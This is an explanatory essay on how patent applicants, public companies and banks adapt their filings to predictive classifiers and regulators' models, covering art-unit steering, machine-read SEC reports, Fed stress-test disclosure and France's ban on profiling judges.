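
Patent applicants, like drug companies that read the FDA's rejection letters, can learn from earlier rejections and fix faults before they apply. Some also try to influence which examiner will read their application.

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the United States, the inventor applies to the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where an examiner checks whether the invention is new, not obvious, clearly described and of a kind the law allows people to patent. The application describes the invention and ends with the *claims*, numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. Ebrahim (2019), in *Automation and Predictive Analytics in Patent Prosecution*, describes the process as a negotiation that applicants typically begin by asking for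 the broadest patent they might get. The examiner rejects some claims, the applicant narrows them or argues, and the examiner decides again.

### How an application reaches an examiner

Examiners work in *art units*, groups that each handle one technology. In the traditional procedure described in LexisNexis' *CPC Classification*, a classification expert gives the application a symbol for its technology, the symbol determines the art unit, and the unit's supervisor chooses an examiner.

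Many inventions could fit several classification symbols. Software for paying at a parking meter might count as data processing, wireless communication or a way of doing business. The classifier's choice depends partly on how the applicant's lawyer describes the invention.

That choice matters because art units differ in their *allowance rate*, the share of applications that end in a patent. For computer-related inventions, IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair*, a 2020 article for patent lawyers, put the rate at 80% or more in some units, 40% or less in others and below 10% in a few. The units with the worst reputation are in Technology Center 3600 and handle business methods, such as new ways to bill customers. These differences may be mostly confined to software. One reader who works on chemical and biotechnology patents commented that neither they nor their colleagues had noticed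 large differences between units in those fields.

A unit may have a low allowance rate because it receives weaker applications rather than because its examiners are stricter, just as a court's dismissal rate depends partly on the cases it gets. Another reader, David Lewis, counted 217 recent appeals in the business-method class and found that the USPTO's appeal judges had upheld the examiner outright in 149 and reversed outright in 42. Lewis suspected that the judges shared the examiners' bias, but weak applications could also explain these numbers.

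### Rewording a draft until the forecast improves

Lawyers advised one another on how to steer applications before they had software for it. Law360's *6 Ways to Guide Applications Under New Patent Classification* suggested that understanding the classification system might let a lawyer direct an application to a particular art unit. Software makes this much easier. Users of LexisNexis' tool can enter part of a draft to see which units are likely to receive it and how favourable their examiners are. The tool can also list language to add or leave out. Patent Bots sells a neural network, trained on public USPTO data, that shows the five most likely units and the words in the claims associated with each prediction. The user can then change the claims and run the prediction again.

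An IPWatchdog article describes a test of an older version of the LexisNexis tool on an invention for charging electric cars. For a detailed claim, the tool gave a 52% chance of assignment to a unit that allowed about 82% of applications. A much shorter claim got nearly the same forecast, although a business-method unit came third on the list. Adding the step "billing an account of the user for the power received" to the short claim switched the forecast to the business-method units. The article advised against claiming anything to do with payment.

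Leaving out the billing step would broaden the claim as well as change the invention's label. A company infringes this kind of claim only if it carries out every step, so a claim without billing also covers a company that gives the electricity away. The broader claim might overlap with more earlier inventions, so an applicant who dropped the step to reach an easier unit could find the patent harder to get.

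It isn't clear how well this works. A reader asked IPWatchdog's author how accurate the forecasts were in practice, and nobody in the discussion had any data. Patent Bots quotes lawyers who say its tool helped them reach better units, but those lawyers know only which unit received the final draft, so they can't tell whether the USPTO would have sent the original to a different one.

### The Alice ruling

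Steering applications towards favourable examiners became more attractive after the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, which made many software and business-method patents harder to get. Under the *Alice* test, an examiner first asks whether a claim is about an abstract idea, such as a basic business practice carried out on a computer. If it is, the claim fails unless it adds an "inventive concept" that makes it more than a claim to the idea itself.

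USPTO economists Toole and Pairolero measured the effect in *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) by comparing 33 technology classes that had featured in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 that had not. They looked at how often an examiner's first decision on an application included a rejection because the invention was not of a kind that anyone could patent.

| First decisions with an eligibility rejection | Before *Alice* | After *Alice* |
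|---|---|---|
| Affected technologies | 21.1% | 28.3% |
| Other technologies | 5.4% | 6.2% |

The rate rose by about 6.5 percentage points more in the affected technologies than in the others. Toole and Pairolero attributed 4.7 points to *Alice* after adjusting for the examiner, the technology, the month, and the number and length of claims. The effect on business methods alone was probably larger, because the 33 affected classes also included elevators and radio antennas.

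Toole and Pairolero used only applications filed before the ruling, so nobody could have drafted them with *Alice* in mind. They also used only the first decision, which an examiner makes before much negotiation. Their 4.7-point figure therefore measures how examiners applied the new law, with very little room for steering by applicants. In *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, Kesan and Wang (2020) studied applicants as well as examiners and found more eligibility rejections in bioinformatics, business methods and software. Applicants in bioinformatics had difficulty overcoming them, while reactions in business methods and software were more mixed.

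Two other results from Toole and Pairolero help explain why lawyers cared so much about wording and assignment. The increase in rejections was larger for applications with more abstract language, although abstract language may just be a sign of an abstract invention. Examiners in the same technology also began to differ more in how often they made these rejections, so an applicant could gain more by reaching a lenient one. By the end of 2015, this variation had grown by 26% in the affected technologies relative to the others.

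The USPTO then reversed much of this itself. A memo to examiners in April 2018 cut the rate of eligibility rejections in the affected technologies by 1.6 percentage points, and new guidance in January 2019 cut it by another 11.6. Variation between examiners fell by 44% in the year after the guidance. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2017 would have predicted far too many rejections in 2019, even if no applicant had reworded an application.

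### Steering, different inventions or different law?

Patent language changed after *Alice*. IPWatchdog's *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice* reports that the average first claim in newly issued patents stayed at around 250 words from 2010 to 2014, then grew by about 8.5% between 2015 and 2016 and by another 16% the year after. The number of different words also grew, so the added length wasn't just repetition. The article treats this as a welcome change because longer claims are usually narrower. But it also cites a report that far fewer new applications were being placed in the business-method class, and raises the concern that lawyers were using terms like "artificial intelligence" to hide what their inventions were for.

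The longer claims are weak evidence of steering. The article's data cover only applications that became patents, many of which were filed before *Alice*. Applicants may have added much of the extra wording when they narrowed their claims in response to a rejection. The average claim in an issued patent would also get longer if examiners rejected more applications with short claims, even if lawyers didn't change how they wrote.

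The drop in business-method filings is more consistent with steering, but companies may have stopped trying to patent business methods. Kesan and Wang cite scholars who thought the uncertainty might lead some inventors to keep their work secret instead. Classifiers might also have changed how they sorted applications.

Some lawyers tried to steer their applications away from certain examining units, but they didn't always succeed. A commenter on the 2017 article wrote that their firm did everything it could to stay out of Technology Center 3600 and that none of their own applications had gone there since *Alice*. Another commenter, Mark Nowotarski, had talked to the chief patent counsel of a large credit card company, who was confident that its outside lawyers knew how to avoid the business-method units. When Nowotarski looked up the company's applications, the USPTO was still classifying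 them as business methods.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could collect drafts of the same application from before and after lawyers used a prediction tool, and ask the USPTO's classifiers to sort both without knowing which was which. The invention and the law would be the same for both, so any difference in assignment would come from the wording. The USPTO could also have examiners in two units assess copies of the same application to find out whether a different unit improves the chance of a patent.

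### When rewording is worth the cost

In machine learning, this behavior belongs to the study of *strategic classification*, in which people who know something about how a classifier works change what they submit to get a better result. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, credit a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues with helping to formalize the problem. In its simplest form, an applicant alters the text if the expected gain is larger than the cost of altering it. For a patent applicant choosing between wordings, that condition is

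$$(q_1-q_0)(a_E-a_H)V>c,$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the chances of reaching the easier unit with the original and the new wording, $a_E$ and $a_H$ are the allowance rates of the easier and the harder unit, $V$ is the value of the patent and $c$ is the cost of redrafting.

Suppose the USPTO receives 200 applications a year for a certain kind of software, and 100 of them mention billing in their claims. It sends 90 of those 100 to a business-method unit, which allows 40% of applications, and the other ten to a software unit, which allows 80%. Of the 100 applications that don't mention billing, it sends 90 to the software unit.

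Removing the billing step should raise the application's chance of reaching the software unit from 10% to 90%. If the units' allowance rates apply to this application, its chance of becoming a patent rises from 44% to 76%. For a patent worth $50,000, the expected gain is $16,000 before the cost of redrafting. If that cost is $6,000, including the value lost through less suitable claims, rewording is worthwhile for this patent and any other worth more than $18,750 with the same change in odds.

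Now suppose 80 of the 100 applicants with a billing step remove it. The USPTO's classifiers notice that the rest of the application still covers billing, and send 60 of the 80 to the business-method unit anyway. A reworded application then has a 25% chance of reaching the software unit. Rewording raises the chance of a patent by six percentage points, which is worth $3,000, half the cost of rewording.

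A prediction tool that uses only the claims, and was trained on the old data, would still show a 90% chance of reaching the software unit. The USPTO now receives 180 applications without billing in the claims and sends 110 of them to that unit, so retraining the tool on the new data would lower its estimate to 61%. That is too low for applicants who never had a billing step and too high for those who removed one. An applicant who relied on the retrained tool would expect to gain about $10,000 by rewording, before the $6,000 cost, but would lose $3,000 on average. The developer could have the tool use the whole application, which would help until lawyers started rewording the rest of it too.

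Allowance rates can also become outdated, as dismissal rates did in Engstrom and Gelbach's example of the two courts. If the classifiers miss the rewording, but applications with billing have a 40% chance of allowance with any examiner, the applicants gain nothing and the software unit's allowance rate falls from 80% to about 64%.

### Company reports written for machines

The best causal evidence that people tailor official filings to software readers comes from company reports. Public companies in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which posts them online. Cao and colleagues studied about 325,000 of these reports to see whether companies wrote differently when they expected software to read them.

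The researchers couldn't observe the software directly, so they used download records. They counted all downloads by known web crawlers as machine downloads, as well as a day's downloads from any internet address that downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies that day. By this measure, machine downloads grew from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. For each new report, they estimated the expected machine readership from downloads of the company's reports over roughly the previous year, so reactions to the new report couldn't affect the estimate.

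In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Until then, people who measured the tone of company reports had mostly used a general list from Harvard, which counts routine financial words like "liability" as negative. Investors and researchers widely adopted the new list for their software. If companies were writing for that software, those whose reports were often read by machines should have started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on Harvard's.

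Companies cut back on words from the new list, such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "alleged". Before 2011, the use of negative words on that list, relative to Harvard's, moved in much the same way at companies with many machine readers and at those with few, but then the two groups diverged. According to Cao and colleagues, a company whose expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher cut its use of the listed words by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points of the text, or about one word in every thousand. That is 5% of the average number of listed words. The use of words on Harvard's list showed no such drop.

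The end of the financial crisis could explain part of the general decline in negative words, since companies had less bad news to report, but not why the decline was larger at companies with more machine readers. The result also held after the researchers adjusted for forced departures of chief executives, restructurings and corrections to past accounts. Companies about to raise money cut the listed words more, and companies with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less, as one would expect if they were weighing the benefit of a better tone against the risk of misleading people.

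Google's release of the language model BERT in 2018 allowed a second test. BERT considers how words work together in a sentence, so avoiding a list of words is not enough to change its rating. The SEC's download data had ended by then, so Cao and colleagues instead measured the share of each company owned by investors likely to use AI. Companies in which these investors owned more reduced their proportion of BERT-rated negative sentences significantly more than other companies did. The 2011 result is stronger because this test covers only 2016 to 2019 and measures readership less directly.

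The word list also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011, possibly because companies had learned to avoid the words, which made the words less informative. But Cao and colleagues point out that signals like this often weaken once researchers publish them, and one common explanation is that investors trade on the signals.

Companies were writing mainly for software used by investors, not by the SEC. Of the ten firms whose programs downloaded the most filings, five were hedge funds that trade on statistical models, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, and most of the others were brokers and banks. A patent examiner can question an applicant and demand changes, which an investor's program can't do. The study is therefore good evidence that people adapt official documents to software when money depends on it, but it doesn't show how much they would adapt them for an examiner,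 or for an AI system that advises a judge.

### How the USPTO has responded

In October 2020 the USPTO began to assign applications directly to individual examiners. Its stated aim was to make better use of examiners' expertise, not to stop applicants from steering applications to favourable examiners. Each application gets several symbols from a newer classification system, and an algorithm compares the symbols that match its claims with the applications each examiner has handled before. Hirshfeld, who ran the USPTO's patent examination at the time, said the USPTO wanted to build a technological profile of every examiner, according to Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*.

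A commenter on IPWatchdog's 2020 article, writing as "An Examiner", expected this to make the LexisNexis tool useless unless the company reprogrammed it to target individual examiners. In principle, applicants could still have steered their applications, because the claims still determined which symbols counted. But the new procedure also let examiners challenge an application's symbols, and a successful challenge could send the application to someone else. An examiner who received a billing application disguised as general software could get it reassigned this way. If nobody challenged the symbols, the application would become part of that examiner's profile, and the algorithm might send the examiner more like it.

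The new procedure didn't last long enough to show whether it would reduce steering. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023) found that the two contractors who classified new applications had average error rates of 19% and 27%, against a contractual limit of 10%. Some examiners complained that they were getting applications they weren't qualified to examine. The USPTO paused the change in August 2022 and went back to the old symbols, and a year later it had not set a date to try again. Frequent classification errors also make steering less reliable, because even a carefully worded application may be misrouted.

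In 2019, Ebrahim proposed a more direct response, a special AI unit inside the USPTO to counter applicants' advantage in information. Ebrahim argued that companies can afford better prediction tools than the USPTO has, so applicants will know more and more about examiners while examiners learn little about how applicants prepared their filings. Engstrom raised a similar concern about lawsuits in which only the defendant has good forecasts, but in patent examination the party with less information makes the decision.

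More recently, the USPTO has tried giving applicants some of the information an examiner would use. In a pilot that opened in October 2025, an AI tool searched for earlier patents and publications similar to the invention, and the USPTO sent the applicant a ranked list of up to ten before an examiner began work. The applicant could then amend the application, ask for a delay, abandon it for a partial refund or do nothing (USPTO, *Automated Search Pilot Program*). The examiner could use the list or ignore it (Borella 2026).

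The list is a partial forecast of the examiner's objections and could be self-negating. If it includes a document that would have led to a rejection, the applicant can avoid the rejection by narrowing the claims. Applicants who find that someone else has already published their invention may withdraw, which would raise the allowance rate among those who remain. Applicants have less room for trial and error than with Patent Bots' tool, because they get only one search, after filing, and can't add anything to the invention that the application didn't already disclose.

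Few applicants asked to take part at first. In spring 2026 Osha Attorneys reported that the USPTO had received 169 requests and granted 76, against an original target of 1,600. The USPTO waived the fee, extended the deadline to June 1 and doubled the target to 3,200, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026). The USPTO's director, John Squires, has called the pilot the first of many planned AI pilots in patent examination.

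The pilot has closed. The USPTO planned to study how the search results affected applicants' behaviour and to ask participants whether the list was useful, but its account of the program gives no results. Comparing participants with other applicants would be misleading, because people who volunteer for an early search may be more careful or more worried about their inventions. In a future pilot, the USPTO could run the search for every volunteer and send the list to a random half. The group without the list would show how often the tool finds the documents that examiners later cite, when applicants can't react to its results. Comparing the two groups would show how much the list changes applicants' amendments, withdrawals and chances of getting a patent.

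## Bank stress tests and the disclosure of the regulator's models

The USPTO's search pilot gave patent applicants some of the evidence an examiner would use. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has disclosed much more to the country's largest banks. In October 2025, after years of withholding some of the details, it published the models it uses to work out how much capital each bank must hold.

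A bank's capital is the money it has raised from shareholders or kept from past profits, rather than borrowed. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Shareholders usually want the bank to pay out whatever capital it doesn't need, so banks care a great deal about how much the Fed requires.

### From an invented recession to a capital requirement

Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and specifies how unemployment, house prices, share prices and other variables would move each quarter. It puts this scenario and detailed data from each bank into its models, which project the bank's losses and revenue. It publishes the results in June. The recession usually doesn't happen, so nobody can check the projected losses against real ones.

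Since 2020 the result has determined part of each bank's requirement, the *stress capital buffer*. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that came with the models, explains the calculation. It starts from the bank's capital ratio, which is its common shareholders' capital as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If $r_0$ is the ratio at the start of the test, $r_{\min}$ is the lowest ratio the Fed projects and $d$ is a year of planned dividends on the same scale, the buffer is

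$$\max\{2.5\%,\;(r_0-r_{\min})+d\}.$$

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. The Fed's models project that the ratio would fall to 9.5% in the stress test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is the 2.5-point fall plus the dividends, or 3%. The Fed adds this buffer to a 4.5% minimum and, for the most important banks, a surcharge, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. If the models had put the low point at 8.5%, the bank's capital requirement would have been $5 billion higher.

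A bank that can't predict its buffer has to hold extra capital in case the next stress test result is bad. If it could predict the buffer, it could hold less extra capital and work out which loans are worth making, given the capital they will tie up. Unlike a litigant, the bank is forecasting a decision that comes mostly from a computer model, so it could calculate the result if it had the model and the scenario.

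### How predictable the results became

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) measured how well one year's results predicted the next year's. It used the 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 rounds, the four for which the Fed had published losses for individual banks. Eighteen banks took part in all four.

Across banks and types of loan, the correlation between projected losses in consecutive stress tests was 0.96 for 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 for 2013 and 2014. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

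Much of that reflects the banks' sizes. In the 2014 test the median bank's projected loan losses were $5.5 billion and the largest bank's were $55.5 billion, so anyone who knew which banks were big could forecast losses fairly well. Loss rates, which divide the losses by the amount lent, are harder to predict, and their correlations were lower.

| Correlation of loss rates | 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
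|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Business loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Commercial real estate | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| All loans together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Every correlation rose, but the trend is based on only two pairs of years and at most 18 banks. In so small a sample, one outlier can also change the correlations a lot. In 2013 the Fed projected that Goldman Sachs would lose 49.8% of its business loans, and without that figure the correlations for all loans together are 0.84 and 0.90.

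Trading losses were also predictable, which is more surprising because banks change their trading portfolios much faster than their loans. Among the six banks that faced this part of the test every year, the previous year's losses accounted for 91% of the variation in 2013 and 87% in 2014. Glasserman and Tangirala also tried adding the banks' actual loan losses and the returns and volatility of their shares to their forecasts of loss rates. These improved little on forecasts from the previous year's loss rate alone, so a more elaborate model would probably not have done much better.

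### Two scenarios with nearly the same results

The 2014 test had an "adverse" scenario and a "severely adverse" one. Each scenario had 252 values, covering 28 economic variables over nine quarters, so the two could have differed in many ways. For example, one could have hit mortgages hardest and the other business loans.

For each of the 30 banks in that round, Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each loan type's loss rate in one scenario against its loss rate in the other and fitted a straight line. On average, the line accounted for 96% of the variation (an R² of 0.96). Bank of America's projected losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in the severe scenario, with little variation between types of loan.

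A high R² for a single bank is not very surprising, because each line was fitted to at most seven points and credit card loans lose more than mortgages in almost any recession. But the pattern also appeared when they compared banks on one type of loan at a time, with R² between 0.90 and almost 1, so the Fed had in effect run the same scenario at two levels of severity. They concluded that the pattern probably came from the way the test worked, since real losses should respond to different shocks in more complicated ways.

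### What a predictable test is worth

The first test, in 2009, was useful because investors didn't know what it would find. Banks couldn't credibly say how much they would lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. Regulators found that ten of 19 banks needed another $75 billion between them, and nine of the ten raised their share from private sources within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech by Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009.

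By 2014 share prices hardly reacted to the stress test results. Glasserman and Tangirala took each bank's share return on the day after the announcement, removed the part that the overall market explained and compared the rest with the bank's projected loss rate. The correlation was 0.12. It was 0.29 when they used only the part of the loss rate that a simple forecast had missed. That correlation should have been negative, because unexpectedly bad results should lower a bank's share price. Neither figure was statistically significant.

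This is weak evidence that the results contained little news. With 17 banks, only a correlation stronger than about 0.48 would have been statistically significant at the usual level. Glasserman and Tangirala also caution that the Fed released other news about the banks at the same time.

A predictable test can still do some good because it makes banks hold capital and invest in measuring their risks. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that actual crises are much harder to predict than the test. A bank that arranges its business around one familiar recession scenario may take on risks that the test doesn't cover and that are harder to notice.

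### Why the correlations don't prove gaming

Glasserman and Tangirala give mostly benign explanations for the predictability of the results. Banks' loan portfolios change slowly, the Fed's scenarios and models had become more stable, and banks had made the test routine with help from consultants and software vendors. Two other explanations involve banks reacting to the test, which gives them a reason to avoid investments with high capital requirements and to bring their own risk estimates into line with the Fed's.

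The correlations can't separate these causes. Even if a bank never thinks about the test, its results will be similar each year if its loans stay similar. Gaming could make results less predictable while banks are adjusting, because a bank that sells half its credit card loans when the test projects high losses on them will get a very different result the next year. Once all the banks have finished adjusting, the correlations would be high again.

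Some gaming would not affect the test results at all, so nobody could detect it from them. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 5% loss on every loan of a certain type, but a bank knows that half of its loans would lose 2% and the other half 8%. If the bank replaces its safer loans with risky ones, which earn more interest, its projected loss stays at 5%, but its real loss in a recession would rise from 5% to 8%. The relation between the type of loan and its losses has changed, which is a concept shift in Fybish and Susnjak's terms.

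Barr gives the most specific example of banks actually gaming the tests. In the late 2010s some banks bought short-term "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have given little protection in a real downturn, because a bank would have had to keep renewing them as the economy got worse and their price rose sharply. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

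Barr did not name the banks or say how many there were, so the episode is good evidence that gaming happens but weak evidence of how common it is. The banks also did it without the Fed's equations, since they only needed to expect that the next scenario would be another deep recession.

Researchers could get a better estimate from changes in the Fed's models. When the Fed raises its projected losses on one type of loan, they could check whether banks that hold a lot of those loans then sell or hedge more than banks that hold few. They would have to allow for real changes in the loans' risk, which may be why the Fed changed the model. The same design would work for the models that large banks use in the stress tests they must run themselves. Researchers could check whether a bank's loss estimates move towards the Fed's after the Fed publishes a change.

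### The dispute over disclosure

The Fed announced each year's scenario by the middle of February and described its models in general terms, but it didn't publish everything a bank would need to reproduce its own result. It never tried to stop anyone from predicting the results, unlike France, which banned the profiling of judges.

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024 over the lack of disclosure. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group, later set out the legal argument in a joint letter with other groups. They argued that the Fed's models and scenarios have the force of law because the Fed uses them to impose binding requirements. They concluded that both the constitutional right to due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, require the Fed to disclose the models and scenarios and ask for comments.

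The Fed had announced in the same month as the lawsuit that it would do so. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, who took charge of the Fed's bank supervision in 2025, said she was disappointed that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

Under the October 2025 proposal, the Fed would publish full documentation of its models every year and invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The documentation would include equations, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations, according to 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later speech by Bowman. The Fed would also say which alternatives it had considered.

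#### Bowman's case

Bowman's main argument for disclosure is that it would make the Fed more accountable. If the Fed's model overstates the losses on a bank's loans, the bank may have to hold billions of dollars more capital than it should, and it can't challenge the model's equations without seeing them. Outside researchers can't point out where the model understates losses, either. Bowman also expects disclosure to make the test fairer and strengthen market discipline, according to *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* (Hintze, 2026).

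The Fed also argues in its proposal, on economic grounds, that banks can plan further ahead if they know how much capital a new line of business will need, and may be able to lend more to households and companies. There is some evidence that the Fed listens to comments. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reported that two provisions in the final framework came from the public.

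#### Barr's objections

Barr, who ran bank supervision before Bowman, compared full disclosure to handing out the exam questions in advance. Barr's first concern about gaming in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) is that banks will buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate. Banks may also make their balance sheets look safer around the time of the test, or use temporary hedges like those of the late 2010s. Barr also warns of a "model monoculture", in which many banks work from the same equations and may crowd into the same assets and spend less on their own risk models.

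Barr also expects banks to object to the parts of a model that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about the parts that lower them, so each round of comments could reduce capital a little.

Another worry is that public review will slow changes to the models. In his speech, Barr cited the stress tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Those tests became formulaic before the 2008 crisis and missed the companies' growing risks. That precedent supports the argument about outdated models better than the argument about gaming.

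Barr calculated that changes to three groups of models in the proposal would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed thought a change to its revenue model would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. His figure measures the effect of the Fed's own proposed changes, not of gaming. He complained that the Fed admitted in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much.

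#### What banks learn from the equations

Bowman and Barr are arguing about two ways a bank could use the regulator's equations. Last year's stress test result already gave a bank a good idea of its next one if it changed nothing. With the equations, the bank can also calculate how its result would change if it swapped one asset for another. It can use that calculation to plan its lending, or to look for assets whose risk the model understates.

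The harm from the second use depends on how accurate the models are. If the Fed's model were right about every asset, a bank that wanted a lower capital requirement would have to become safer. If the model has large errors, the bank can profit from finding them, just as patent applicants in strategic classification can profit from finding the right words. Public comment may remove some errors, which is the best reply to Barr. But the banks are often best placed to spot an error in their own favor, and they have no reason to report it.

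### The frozen buffers and the final rule

On February 4, 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) approved that year's scenarios but voted to keep banks' existing capital buffers until 2027. Bowman said that waiting would let the Fed correct its models in light of the comments. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the freeze left requirements at outdated levels. He saw it as an example of the stagnation that the comment process would cause.

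According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, another governor, Lisa Cook, acknowledged that banks might adjust their balance sheets after seeing proposed scenarios, and she supported the freeze partly because she thought it would limit this in 2026. Banks would gain little from improving their results that year because the results wouldn't change their capital requirements.

In results released on June 24, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the banks would lose more than $708 billion but that their overall capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points. That was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed had left its models largely unchanged, but Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the banks may have become safer or more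 profitable. The small fall therefore does not by itself show that banks gamed the test.

Researchers could still use the freeze to compare how banks adjusted their balance sheets for the 2026 test, when the result didn't count, with how they adjust them once it counts again. The comparison would be imperfect because the Fed published the proposed scenarios more than three months before it voted for the freeze, and in those months banks may have prepared for a test they expected to count.

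The Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Every year it will ask for comments on the scenarios and on material model changes, and it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's last two results. According to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by the Chinese journalist 鲍, the averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models on which the public has commented. Barr voted against the reforms and warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Bowman said the public would have more assurance that the test properly reflected the risks banks take.

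### Averaging two results

The Fed expects the reforms to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If $x_t$ is a bank's result in year $t$, the change in its averaged buffer from one year to the next is

$$\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}}{2}-\frac{x_{t-1}+x_{t-2}}{2}=\frac{x_t-x_{t-2}}{2}.$$

If the results vary at random around a steady level, averaging two years' results halves the typical yearly change in the buffer. This is because the average changes by half the difference between results two years apart, which typically differ by about as much as two in a row. Averaging helps less when a bank's risk is really changing. If the results rise by half a point every year, the averaged buffer rises by the same amount each year, after a delay.

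Averaging makes the requirement easier to predict, because the bank already knows one of the two results. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected when the Fed first proposed averaging, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

Averaging does little to discourage gaming. Suppose a bank's result would be 4% every year, but in the second year the bank buys a hedge that lowers the result to 3%.

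| Year | Test result | Buffer from one result | Buffer from two-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 (with the hedge) | 3% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The hedge saves the bank one point of capital for one year under the old rule and half a point for two years under the new one, so it is worth about the same under both. When a bank takes on more risk, only half of the increase counts in the first year.

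### More varied scenarios

Glasserman and Tangirala suggested making the scenarios more varied. The Fed could make the adverse and severely adverse scenarios different in kind, or run many more scenarios. Their most ambitious suggestion was to model how trouble at one bank spreads to others, which would give a wider range of outcomes than testing each bank separately.

Suppose a bank can divide its money between two assets. Asset A loses 10% in a recession with falling interest rates and 2% in one with rising rates. Asset B loses 2% when rates fall and 10% when they rise. If the Fed always tests the recession with falling rates, the bank can put everything in B and show a loss of only 2%. If the Fed tests both recessions and counts the worse result, putting everything in B shows a loss of 10%. The bank then does best by splitting its money equally, which limits the loss to 6% in either recession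 and makes the bank safer.

The second scenario helps only because it hits different assets. If it were the first recession made 25% worse, the bank would still put everything in B. The two scenarios of 2014 were nearly like this.

The final rule takes a small step in this direction. According to 鲍, banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. But the Fed will publish its scenarios for comment before the test, so a bank can still look for the mix of assets that does best in them.

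When Barr was in charge of supervision, the Fed ran extra scenarios that had no effect on capital requirements, including one with high inflation in a stagnant economy and others in which large trading partners failed. Barr would like the whole test to have no effect on capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would set the buffers high enough to keep total capital the same, and the Fed could keep its models secret and change them quickly. Barr accepts that requirements would then fit each bank's risks less closely. Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued the Fed, told Banking Dive that the plan was poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

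Barr's plan would remove the main reward for predicting the stress test, but banks would still have a reason to study whatever rule replaced it. Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks can adapt to any fixed scheme, including one that assigns a standard risk weight to each type of asset.

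## France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform makes it a crime to reuse data that identify judges or court clerks in order to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The offence is a *délit*, the middle of France's three classes of offence, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, as Zambrano (2025) notes in *The Judge Variable*.

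Published rulings still name the judges. Anyone may read a judge's past custody rulings, but a company may not analyze them to predict how that judge will rule next. It can apparently still compare whole courts, because the ban covers only data about judges' identities. If one judge hears every custody case in a small court, forecasting the court's custody rulings also means forecasting that judge's.

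### How the ban came about

In 2016 France passed a law to put court decisions online for free. The same year Anthony Sypniewski and a colleague built SupraLegem, a website that let users search decisions by court, topic and winner. A union of administrative judges complained that the site had ranked judges by their rulings in immigration cases, which could label them as "for" or "against" foreigners. The colleague, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, denies in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that the pair meant to score judges, saying that they wanted a tool for tax research and that judges' names did not improve their model.

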